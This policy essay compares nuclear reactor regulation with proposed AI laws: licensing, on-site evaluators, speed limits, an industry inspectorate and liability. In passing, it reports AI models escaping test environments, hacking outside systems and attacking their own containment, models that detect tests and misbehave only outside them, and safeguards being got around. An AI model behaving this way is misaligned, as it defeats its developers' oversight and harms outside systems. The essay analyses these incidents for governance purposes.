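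The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. This timing is a weakness, because the intrusions disclosed in the summer of 2026 happened during testing, before any release decision could have stopped them. A reactor can't harm anyone until its owner loads the fuel, so the AEC could wait until then to issue an operating licence, but an AI agent can do harm as soon as its developer gives it a task and an internet connection. The draft SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before the company uses them internally, as well as before release.

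### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, outlines a similar plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His proposed legislation for frontier developers has five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based in the companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and government powers over the pace of development. Companies would assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The evaluators would have roughly an employee's access and would judge whether the company's safety practices were adequate and worked as described. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

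Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, had already praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" in September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argued that a law should require them at every company.

The obvious model for on-site AI evaluators is the NRC's resident inspector, who can walk into a control room unannounced. An evaluator at an AI company would similarly be able to read internal messages, incident logs and training records without having to request them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An evaluator with an employee's access might have seen those warnings.

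More than a year before Three Mile Island, the NRC had a written warning of the mistake that operators would make there, but it never sent the warning to the plants. AI evaluators' warnings could be neglected in the same way. Evaluators therefore need a named official outside the company who must answer them by a deadline, and they need protection if they escalate a warning that goes unanswered.

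Like resident inspectors, on-site evaluators will be able to check only a sample of what goes on. Anthropic's search for further intrusions covered about 481 million records. A person reading 200 a day, 250 days a year, would need more than 9,000 years to read them all. Evaluators will have to use AI models for most of the reading, and if they use the company's own model, it may miss actions that it also failed to recognise as wrong when it took them.

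Expertise is harder to maintain among AI evaluators than among nuclear inspectors. An inspector who learned one pressurised-water reactor in 1985 could still use most of that knowledge in 2005, whereas an evaluator's knowledge of a frontier model may be out of date within a year. The people best able to evaluate models can also usually earn much more by building them. The NRC keeps its resident inspectors independent by rotating them among dozens of sites. AI evaluators could rotate among only about five frontier companies, and each would worry about what an evaluator had learned at a rival.

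Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act draft would work for the government, as resident inspectors do, which is the largest difference between the draft and what Anthropic has done so far. A company that invites evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave. The law Amodei proposes would remove that weakness, provided the company did not also choose and pay the evaluators.

Inspectors on a public salary can still come to share the company's assumptions, which is a subtler kind of capture. Publicly paid NRC reviewers and reactor manufacturers both believed that a full pressuriser meant a full reactor. Davis-Besse had resident inspectors, but acid still ate through its reactor lid. This is a reason to supplement residents who know the site well with occasional visitors from other fields, such as aviation or intelligence work.

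#### A speed limit

Amodei would make companies wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before they used a much more capable model to help build the next one. An agency could lengthen the wait. No such rule existed in the 1960s, when manufacturers sold reactors several times larger than any that utilities had run. A waiting period would give a company some experience with each model before it relied on that model's work.

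Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days may be too short, since Anthropic took seven months to discover the January 2026 intrusion. For a period that short to be useful, companies would need to detect intrusions much faster, and perhaps the period should start only after the company has searched its records.

Lifland's group also estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which under the same model would delay it by about two weeks if companies kept it up. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain, but a pause of two or three months seems unlikely to produce much delay by itself. He favours stopping AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian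 states might then build the most powerful systems first.

The SAFE AI Act draft goes further than Amodei's waiting period. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve or what goes into developing them, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The draft had one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy, when the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs released its outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. That is much shorter than the five years between the Browns Ferry fire and the binding fire rule, but reactors changed very little in that time.

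### An INPO for AI

The American government's main response to the summer's incidents was to ask the companies to police themselves. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord calling for "four layers of controls and auditing". President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

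The accord had no dates at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed that by 31 December they will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

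The accord's auditing arrangement is much weaker than the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American utilities' own inspectorate. All the utilities pay for INPO, so no single utility can fire it after a bad grade, whereas under the accord each developer hires its own auditor. Developers could fix this cheaply by paying into a common fund that assigned the auditors.

There is a good case for going further and building a real counterpart. Engineers from rival companies understand frontier models better than almost any official does, and they would notice shortcuts that a newcomer would miss. They could start within months, without waiting for Congress. Staff might also admit mistakes more freely to fellow engineers whose reports stay private. If one company's test accidentally connected to the internet, an inspectorate could warn the other companies that week, whereas nobody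 sent plant operators the warning in Bert Dunn's memo at Babcock and Wilcox.

Whether it would work depends on conditions that INPO enjoyed and developers mostly lack.

Since 1975, federal law has made reactor owners share the cost of one another's accidents. If the damage exceeds the roughly $500 million of insurance each site carries, every owner can be charged up to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion across the fleet. One owner's carelessness can therefore cost all the others money. AI developers have no such arrangement. A disaster at one developer would probably bring stricter rules for all of them, but after a smaller failure, its customers might move to competitors.

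Insurers charge a utility higher premiums if it gets a bad INPO rating. An AI inspectorate's ratings could have the same effect only if developers had to carry large policies against catastrophic harm, which American law does not require.

When INPO began, utilities competed little with one another. Most had a monopoly in their own area, so a visiting engineer from another company had no customers to win. INPO survived when electricity markets later became competitive, which suggests that it can work with some competition. But how to run a plant well was never much of a trade secret, while an AI company's most valuable knowledge is how to train a better model.

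Cooperation between competitors is also legally risky. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had replied that safety work did not have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

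The suit challenges an alleged agreement about pace, which a shared inspectorate would not have to discuss. It could check whether a test environment is sealed without asking when anyone plans to release a model. So guidance may be enough for inspections and warnings. It is unlikely to be enough for an agreement to slow down, because that would limit what customers can buy. If the country wants a limit on pace, it would be safer for the government to impose it.

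INPO, the nuclear industry's self-policing body, had a regulator behind it. Its criticism of the Peach Bottom plant had consequences only after the NRC shut the plant down. The accord gives no comparable authority to the White House task force that agreed its dates. In a September letter to senators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for compulsory audits and government standards.

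The accord's six signatories also do not include Microsoft, Amazon or the Chinese companies that make the best freely downloadable models. On balance, an AI inspectorate would already be worth having, because it could pass on warnings even if none of these conditions were met. But it would have little power to make a reluctant member act on those warnings until Congress created a regulator and some form of shared liability.

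### Liability on the nuclear model

Cristian Trout has proposed just such a liability regime in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which draws on nuclear law. It would apply to events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have done. For those, a frontier developer's liability would be:

- strict, so victims would not have to prove that the developer had been careless;
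- exclusive, so they would claim from the developer and not from its suppliers or customers;
- limited, so the total would have a ceiling, which makes it possible to insure.

Under Trout's proposal, developers would have to buy insurance, which would supplement regulation rather than replace it. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor their clients, advise them on prevention and lobby for stricter rules, because insurers lose money when a client is careless.

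Fukushima shows the value of strict liability. Victims could claim compensation from TEPCO without waiting for Japanese courts to decide whether its managers were to blame, which took more than a decade. Disputes about whether an AI developer should have foreseen something its model did would probably last at least as long.

The ceiling on liability is more troublesome. Suppose a developer's models have a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the public would benefit from a precaution that removed the danger for $100 million a year. But if the developer's liability stops at $15 billion, its own expected loss is only $15 million a year, and it would lose money by taking the precaution. Removing the ceiling would not help much, since no company could pay $1 trillion. TEPCO had unlimited liability for the Fukushima accident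 but could compensate the victims only with government support.

In a second paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout suggests that the government insure the largest losses and charge each developer a fee based on its risk, as estimated by surveying experts. This would restore the incentive in principle, because the company would pay for the danger before any disaster. But the fee would be only as accurate as the estimates. Two groups of experts looking at the same evidence could put the risk at one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and the second estimate would make the fee a hundred times larger.

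Spreading losses among the developers might be more useful, at least for accidents they could afford. If six companies had to fund a pool as large as the nuclear industry's, each would owe up to about $2.5 billion after a disaster at any of the others. That would give them a reason to care about each other's grades.

Current proposals are less ambitious. The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. Amodei wants to keep ordinary liability, under which a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care. He says, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that obeying AI regulations should not by itself protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that liability alone would be enough. The Kemeny Commission complained that the nuclear industry treated compliance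 as safety, which is a good reason not to make compliance a legal shield. But ordinary liability can discourage companies from writing about dangers, because an internal memo becomes evidence that the company knew of them. Compulsory incident reporting would help, since a company could no longer protect itself by not writing things down.

### Would regulation protect the leaders or stop progress?

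David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that leading companies want rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't. This suspicion is old. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that preceded the November plan, that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn the same accusation.

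Big companies do sometimes use rules this way, and a waiting period that applied equally to everyone could help preserve the leader's advantage. But parts of Amodei's plan don't fit that charge well. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want a federal law that overrode state laws and protected anyone who complied with it from lawsuits, and Amodei opposes both provisions. The bills also target a handful of companies. The draft Great American AI Act, for example, covers only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

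The nuclear cases mostly illustrate the other meaning of the phrase, in which the regulator serves the industry, as Japan's did and the AEC came close to doing. The usual remedy is a regulator that has no duty to promote the industry, gives public reasons for its decisions, and employs staff who don't depend on the companies. Sacks praised the September accord because the companies were "accepting responsibility". But companies that write their own standards and hire their own auditors have more control over their oversight than any of the bills would give them. The Commerce Department is also a slightly awkward place for the new regulator, because part of the department's purpose is to promote American business.

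Trade secrets are another worry. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, as saying that one bill's audits and data-sharing could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk. The NRC has long reviewed manufacturers' confidential designs, so the problem is manageable. But a stolen model is easier to copy and use than a stolen reactor drawing, so evaluators would need security at least as strict as the company's own.

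The most serious objection is that AI's growth could stall, as nuclear power's did while coal plants went on killing people. AI that speeds up medical research could save many lives, so a delay that prevented no accident would have victims, even if nobody could identify them. Amodei, who supports the delay, makes this medical case for AI himself.

The nuclear comparison supports this objection less than it appears to. Regulation was only one cause of the collapse in reactor orders, and the costliest rules were often those that changed when a plant was half built. AI developers and investors who want to avoid that kind of expense should prefer clear requirements before they commit billions to a training run. A 90-day wait is also much shorter than the year or more that the AEC took to process a typical construction permit.

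Accidents can stop an industry as well. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its remaining reactors, including those the tsunami had not touched, and most stayed shut for years. People who fear stagnation therefore have some reason to want a regulator that can block an individual model.

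## Where nuclear power and AI are alike and where they differ

The proposals to license, inspect and insure AI developers assume that nuclear power is a useful guide to AI. People worried about AI were already disputing this in 2013, when they had no dangerous AI systems to study. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon claimed in a draft paper that Rasmussen's study, written before any nuclear accidents, correctly predicted several details of Three Mile Island that earlier experts had missed. They cut the claim from the final version, partly because they had not had time to check it.

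Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to prepare for advanced AI, and asked Jonah Sinick to look into planning for the distant future. Sinick's introduction to the project, *Can we know what to do about AI?*, sets out the objection he was asked to develop: even if AI was likely to arrive later in the century, how could anyone know so far ahead what to do about it?

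Sinick checked the Rasmussen claim and decided that the case had little relevance because many people were already worried about reactors, the issue was highly specific to its field, and Rasmussen's study made a huge number of small predictions instead of a few striking ones. MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades* (2013) lists the case among several that are unlikely to be informative.

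The first reason separated reactors from AI in 2013, but it no longer does. Congress is now debating AI agents that act against their developers' wishes, much as it debated reactor accidents in 1957. General worry about reactors also did not lead the Atomic Energy Commission to prepare for a small leak.

Sinick's second reason still holds for the numbers, since a pump's failure rate doesn't help assess a language model, but the failure to pass on warnings was never specific to reactors. Nobody could have done a detailed study of advanced AI in 2013, because the systems did not exist. Developers and outside reviewers are now doing such studies, and Rasmussen's team was among the first to try anything similar.

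The third reason is a fair caution against cherry-picking. WASH-1400 mentions tidal waves but calls the risk negligible, so crediting it with foreseeing Fukushima would be cherry-picking. Small leaks are a better example of its foresight, because it put them at the top of its list for pressurised-water reactors. A warning can also be overlooked in a long document. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had broken out of a test environment, but the August essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that the details were deep in a 244-page system card.

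Sinick was right about MIRI's question, which was whether people can plan decades ahead. WASH-1400 came out less than four years before Three Mile Island, so it isn't evidence that they can. The case is much more relevant to legislators in 2026, who are dealing with AI systems already in use.

A companion study, MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, lists six features that a historical case should share with artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities. Reactors share about half of them, though MIRI did not make this comparison itself. It was hard to predict when reactors would become dangerous, the world had little experience with them when they did, and they needed careful work in advance. But reactor safety did not depend on a difficult global agreement, policy-makers had little personal stake in it, and even the worst accident would not have been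 a global disaster. The reactor record is therefore better evidence about how engineers and regulators handle warnings than about whether governments could agree on a worldwide limit.

### Forty-three comparisons

Most of the later literature compares AI with nuclear weapons or their control. In 2025 Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that draw on nuclear history to advise on AI, followed up their references, and ended with 43. They cover four problem areas:

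- the early years of a powerful technology, including physicists' attempts at secrecy before the atomic bomb;
- international security, including arms races and deterrence;
- international institutions and agreements, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency;
- safety regulation within a country, with lessons from nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance.

Hatz calls the work on domestic safety relatively new, and the main sources cited for it date from 2024 and 2025. The EU's AI Act and the new government AI safety institutes may have created the demand for this work.

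Many familiar objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology apply mainly to nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that a nuclear framework distracts from practical rules for each sector. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, mentions the objection that states controlled the riskiest nuclear technology in the 1950s, while companies drive AI. Neither objection much weakens the comparison with American power plants, which have practical rules of their own and mostly belonged to private companies. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that OpenAI's former safety lead called for this kind of regulation and wanted "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" for releases of frontier models.

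Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even if the two cases are not closely similar. It can supply concepts, identify approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Even finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is a lesson. This is true, but by that standard any analogy would count as useful, whether or not it fits. A stricter test is whether the analogy leads someone to a precaution they would otherwise have missed, such as requiring developers to report a broken safeguard even if nobody needed it at the time.

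The selection also favours positive verdicts. Hatz excluded works that made no explicit recommendations for AI, so a researcher who, like Sinick, studied a nuclear case and found nothing to recommend would not appear among the 43.

### Known physics and learned behaviour

Engineers could calculate a reactor's decay heat before building it, but nobody has a comparable formula for what a trained AI model will do. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Heidy Khlaaf (2023) explains that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Khlaaf also thinks fault trees are unsuitable for AI because they rely on measured rates of random failure, whereas software fails systematically, because of design faults that remain until someone fixes them.

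But the mistake that ruined the core at Three Mile Island was systematic too. The crews there and at Davis-Besse both cut the injection of cooling water because of their training, and other crews with that training would probably have done the same. Known physics didn't help either, because no manufacturer had done the calculation for such a small leak. In this respect, reactor accidents resemble AI failures more than one would expect from the fault trees.

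As an alternative, Khlaaf borrows the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars. Developers would state the conditions in which a system is meant to work and assess the hazards of each use separately, because a car that is safe on a clear motorway may not be safe in a city or a storm. For a cybersecurity test, the domain could be a sealed network, and the test would stop if a connection to the internet were open.

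The Soviet rule requiring the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core limited the conditions under which a reactor could run. The crew at Chernobyl went below that minimum, and they had no dial showing them the number. An AI developer that limited a system to a set domain would likewise need a reliable way to tell when the system had left it. A narrow domain would also remove much of what customers want from a general-purpose agent.

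Khlaaf wants AI companies to meet nuclear standards of evidence. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that nuclear regulators check every component, down to the concrete, because small failures can combine into a catastrophe. Khlaaf also argues that companies that can't control today's harms, such as discrimination by algorithms, are in no position to control larger ones. Khlaaf opposes a general licensing scheme, arguing that it would cover too much ordinary software and favour a privileged few. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf (2025) accuses AI technologists of "safety revisionism", by which Khlaaf means replacing established safety methods with vague ones to speed up military use.

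The incidents of 2026 support the argument about components. A test connected to the internet by mistake is an ordinary engineering fault that ordinary checks could have caught. The argument is weaker for the model itself, because Khlaaf acknowledged in 2023 that many established software testing methods did not transfer to AI models and that replacements were still unfinished.

### A new model every few months

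The valve at Davis-Besse stuck open 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island. Both plants came from the same manufacturer, so the earlier failure was a good guide to what could happen at Three Mile Island. AI models can change within months, so what an evaluator learns about one model may be wrong about the next. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by early August the UK's AI Security Institute was reporting an incident with Mythos 5.

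AI models change quickly, but so did reactor designs in the 1960s. Some kinds of failure also persist from one model to the next. After Mythos Preview's escape in April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems.

Developers can also correct a model much faster than utilities can rebuild a plant. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes a case from June in which the American government imposed export controls after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model. The controls led Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos for everyone. The government lifted them two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards. After the Browns Ferry fire, regulators took five years to issue a binding fire rule. But a developer can switch off or correct a model this way only if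 the model runs on computers the developer controls.

### Attackers, and models that recognise a test

Valves don't wait for a moment when the backup is out of order, but attackers do. If a safeguard fails on one request in a million, few ordinary users will ever meet the gap, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*

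Nuclear regulators have experience with deliberate harm, since the NRC has long staged mock attacks on plants. They also know that people behave differently when watched, and they partly counter this with unannounced inspections. Unannounced tests work less well on an AI model that can detect from the task itself that it is being tested. If the model misbehaves only outside tests, more tests of the same kind will not reveal it. This difference weakens the comparison with nuclear power more than the missing formulas or the frequent new versions do.

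Containment is the best answer from nuclear power, because a barrier can work whatever caused the accident. Sridhar Iyer of the security company Versa told Kahn and Forlini that controls "must remain external to the model". Clifford Beck gave a similar reason for reactor containments in the 1960s, when he defended using different kinds of barriers.

A capable AI agent, however, can attack its own containment. In July, OpenAI's models got through a long series of barriers, partly by using a previously unknown software flaw. The safeguards committee faced a similar problem in 1966, when it realised that a core melt could break open the containment. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* expects robust containment to take years and predicts there may be many more escapes unless companies deliberately slow AI development.

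### Sites and copies

The NRC knows where every American power reactor is, but anyone with the files can copy an AI model. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) concludes that all attempts at control are futile, including export controls, compulsory kill switches and a pause in research. Most of these controls apply in only one country, many don't affect models that people run on their own computers, and any American lead is only a few months.

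This is a strong argument against expecting to keep an ability secret for long, but a weaker one against trying to anticipate failures. If American companies are a few months ahead, they encounter new dangers first, at a small number of known sites, and everyone else could have a few months' notice. The notice can be much shorter, though. By the time OpenAI disclosed the July attack, it had already made one of the two models involved widely available, while the other was still secret.

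Several works in Hatz's review propose controlling the chips used for training, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Such controls could limit who makes a powerful model, but not who uses it once its maker has released the files.

Copying AI models also has benefits that have no parallel in nuclear power. After OpenAI's models attacked it, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model that it could run itself, because the leading American models kept refusing to examine the attack. A regulator that banned models users can run themselves would also weaken some defenders. Robert Trager of Oxford told Kahn and Forlini that "disarming people creates an obligation to defend them".

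### Does AI need its own Three Mile Island?

Some AI security experts thought governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". The Hugging Face attack is the leading candidate so far. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) called the attack a shift "from theory to reality", and on 3 August fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records.

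Yet earlier incidents had led to very little. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful hacking operations. Congress responded with a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the July incidents got more attention partly because the companies themselves stressed that the incidents mattered. A speaker quoted in IAPP's *AI risks are here* likewise said that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation".

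Three Mile Island fits that observation. Earlier American reactor accidents had killed people but attracted far less notice. This one came just after the film *The China Syndrome* opened, and it took up 40 per cent of the evening television news in its first week. Before the accident, about 60 per cent of Americans supported building more plants and 30 per cent opposed it. Immediately afterwards, support and opposition were each at about 45 per cent.

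The public's fears had little to do with what had gone wrong. In one poll, 36 per cent of respondents believed the accident would cause a mushroom-cloud explosion, which is impossible in a power reactor. The useful reforms, such as the new emergency procedures, came from people who had studied the accident, and Bert Dunn had proposed something similar a year before it. Public pressure made people more willing to consider such ideas, and it helped that somebody already had them. When nobody does, public attention may produce bad rules. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face attack is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

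CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) warns that a disaster could provoke a backlash that stalls AI, as happened with nuclear power. The full article, on Just Security, cites an analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide. Much of that fall probably had other causes, since American utilities had cancelled dozens of orders before the accident. But the article's remedies, such as expert government testers and a central incident-reporting system, would be worth having even if a disaster caused a much smaller backlash.

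Serious nuclear safety rules have sometimes come without a disaster. The AEC adopted its strict 1973 rule on emergency cooling after failed experiments and a public hearing, and the later fire rule followed a near miss. California and the European Union also had AI laws before July 2026. *Warning shots* describes meeting many people who hope for a catastrophe that would force governments to act. It calls this "grim" and points out that concern about AI has grown very fast in 2026 without a catastrophe.

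Hoping for an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would also be reckless, because nobody can choose how severe the first major AI accident will be. Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor but did almost no physical harm outside the plant. The other two major power-reactor accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, each forced more than 100,000 people from their homes.

### Three accidents and many warnings

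When Sinick introduced his project in 2013, a commenter objected that the ratio of successes to failures among hand-picked cases would be "almost meaningless". In *Can we know what to do about AI?*, Sinick replies that the objection assumes a very strong selection effect, and that he was not simply counting successes and failures. The objection is stronger for reactor accidents, which historians study because something went wrong.

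Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima all followed written warnings that people had neglected, but three cases are very few. Even if only 37 per cent of such accidents followed a neglected warning, three in a row would do so about 5 per cent of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37).

Starting from accidents also hides how often warnings are not followed by one. Oak Ridge's analysts counted 169 precursors at American plants between 1969 and 1979, and one large commercial reactor's core was destroyed in that period. A warning preceded each of these three accidents, but a manager who receives a comparable warning should expect it to lead to a destroyed core less than 1 per cent of the time. That risk is enough to justify a small precaution, such as a letter to every plant, but not to shut down an industry.

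Hindsight makes the manager's choice look easier than it was. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* uses Fukushima to show how an ambiguous warning can look "unmistakable" after a disaster. TEPCO's 2008 tsunami estimate now looks prescient because the water came almost that high, but at the time TEPCO also had a much lower official design height to consider. A better way to judge TEPCO is to compare it with the owners of Onagawa and Tokai, who strengthened their defences without knowing what would happen.

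AI researchers can partly avoid this problem by writing down now which incidents they consider precursors, what each might lead to and how likely that is. Investigators of a later accident could then count all the recorded warnings, including those that did not lead to an accident.
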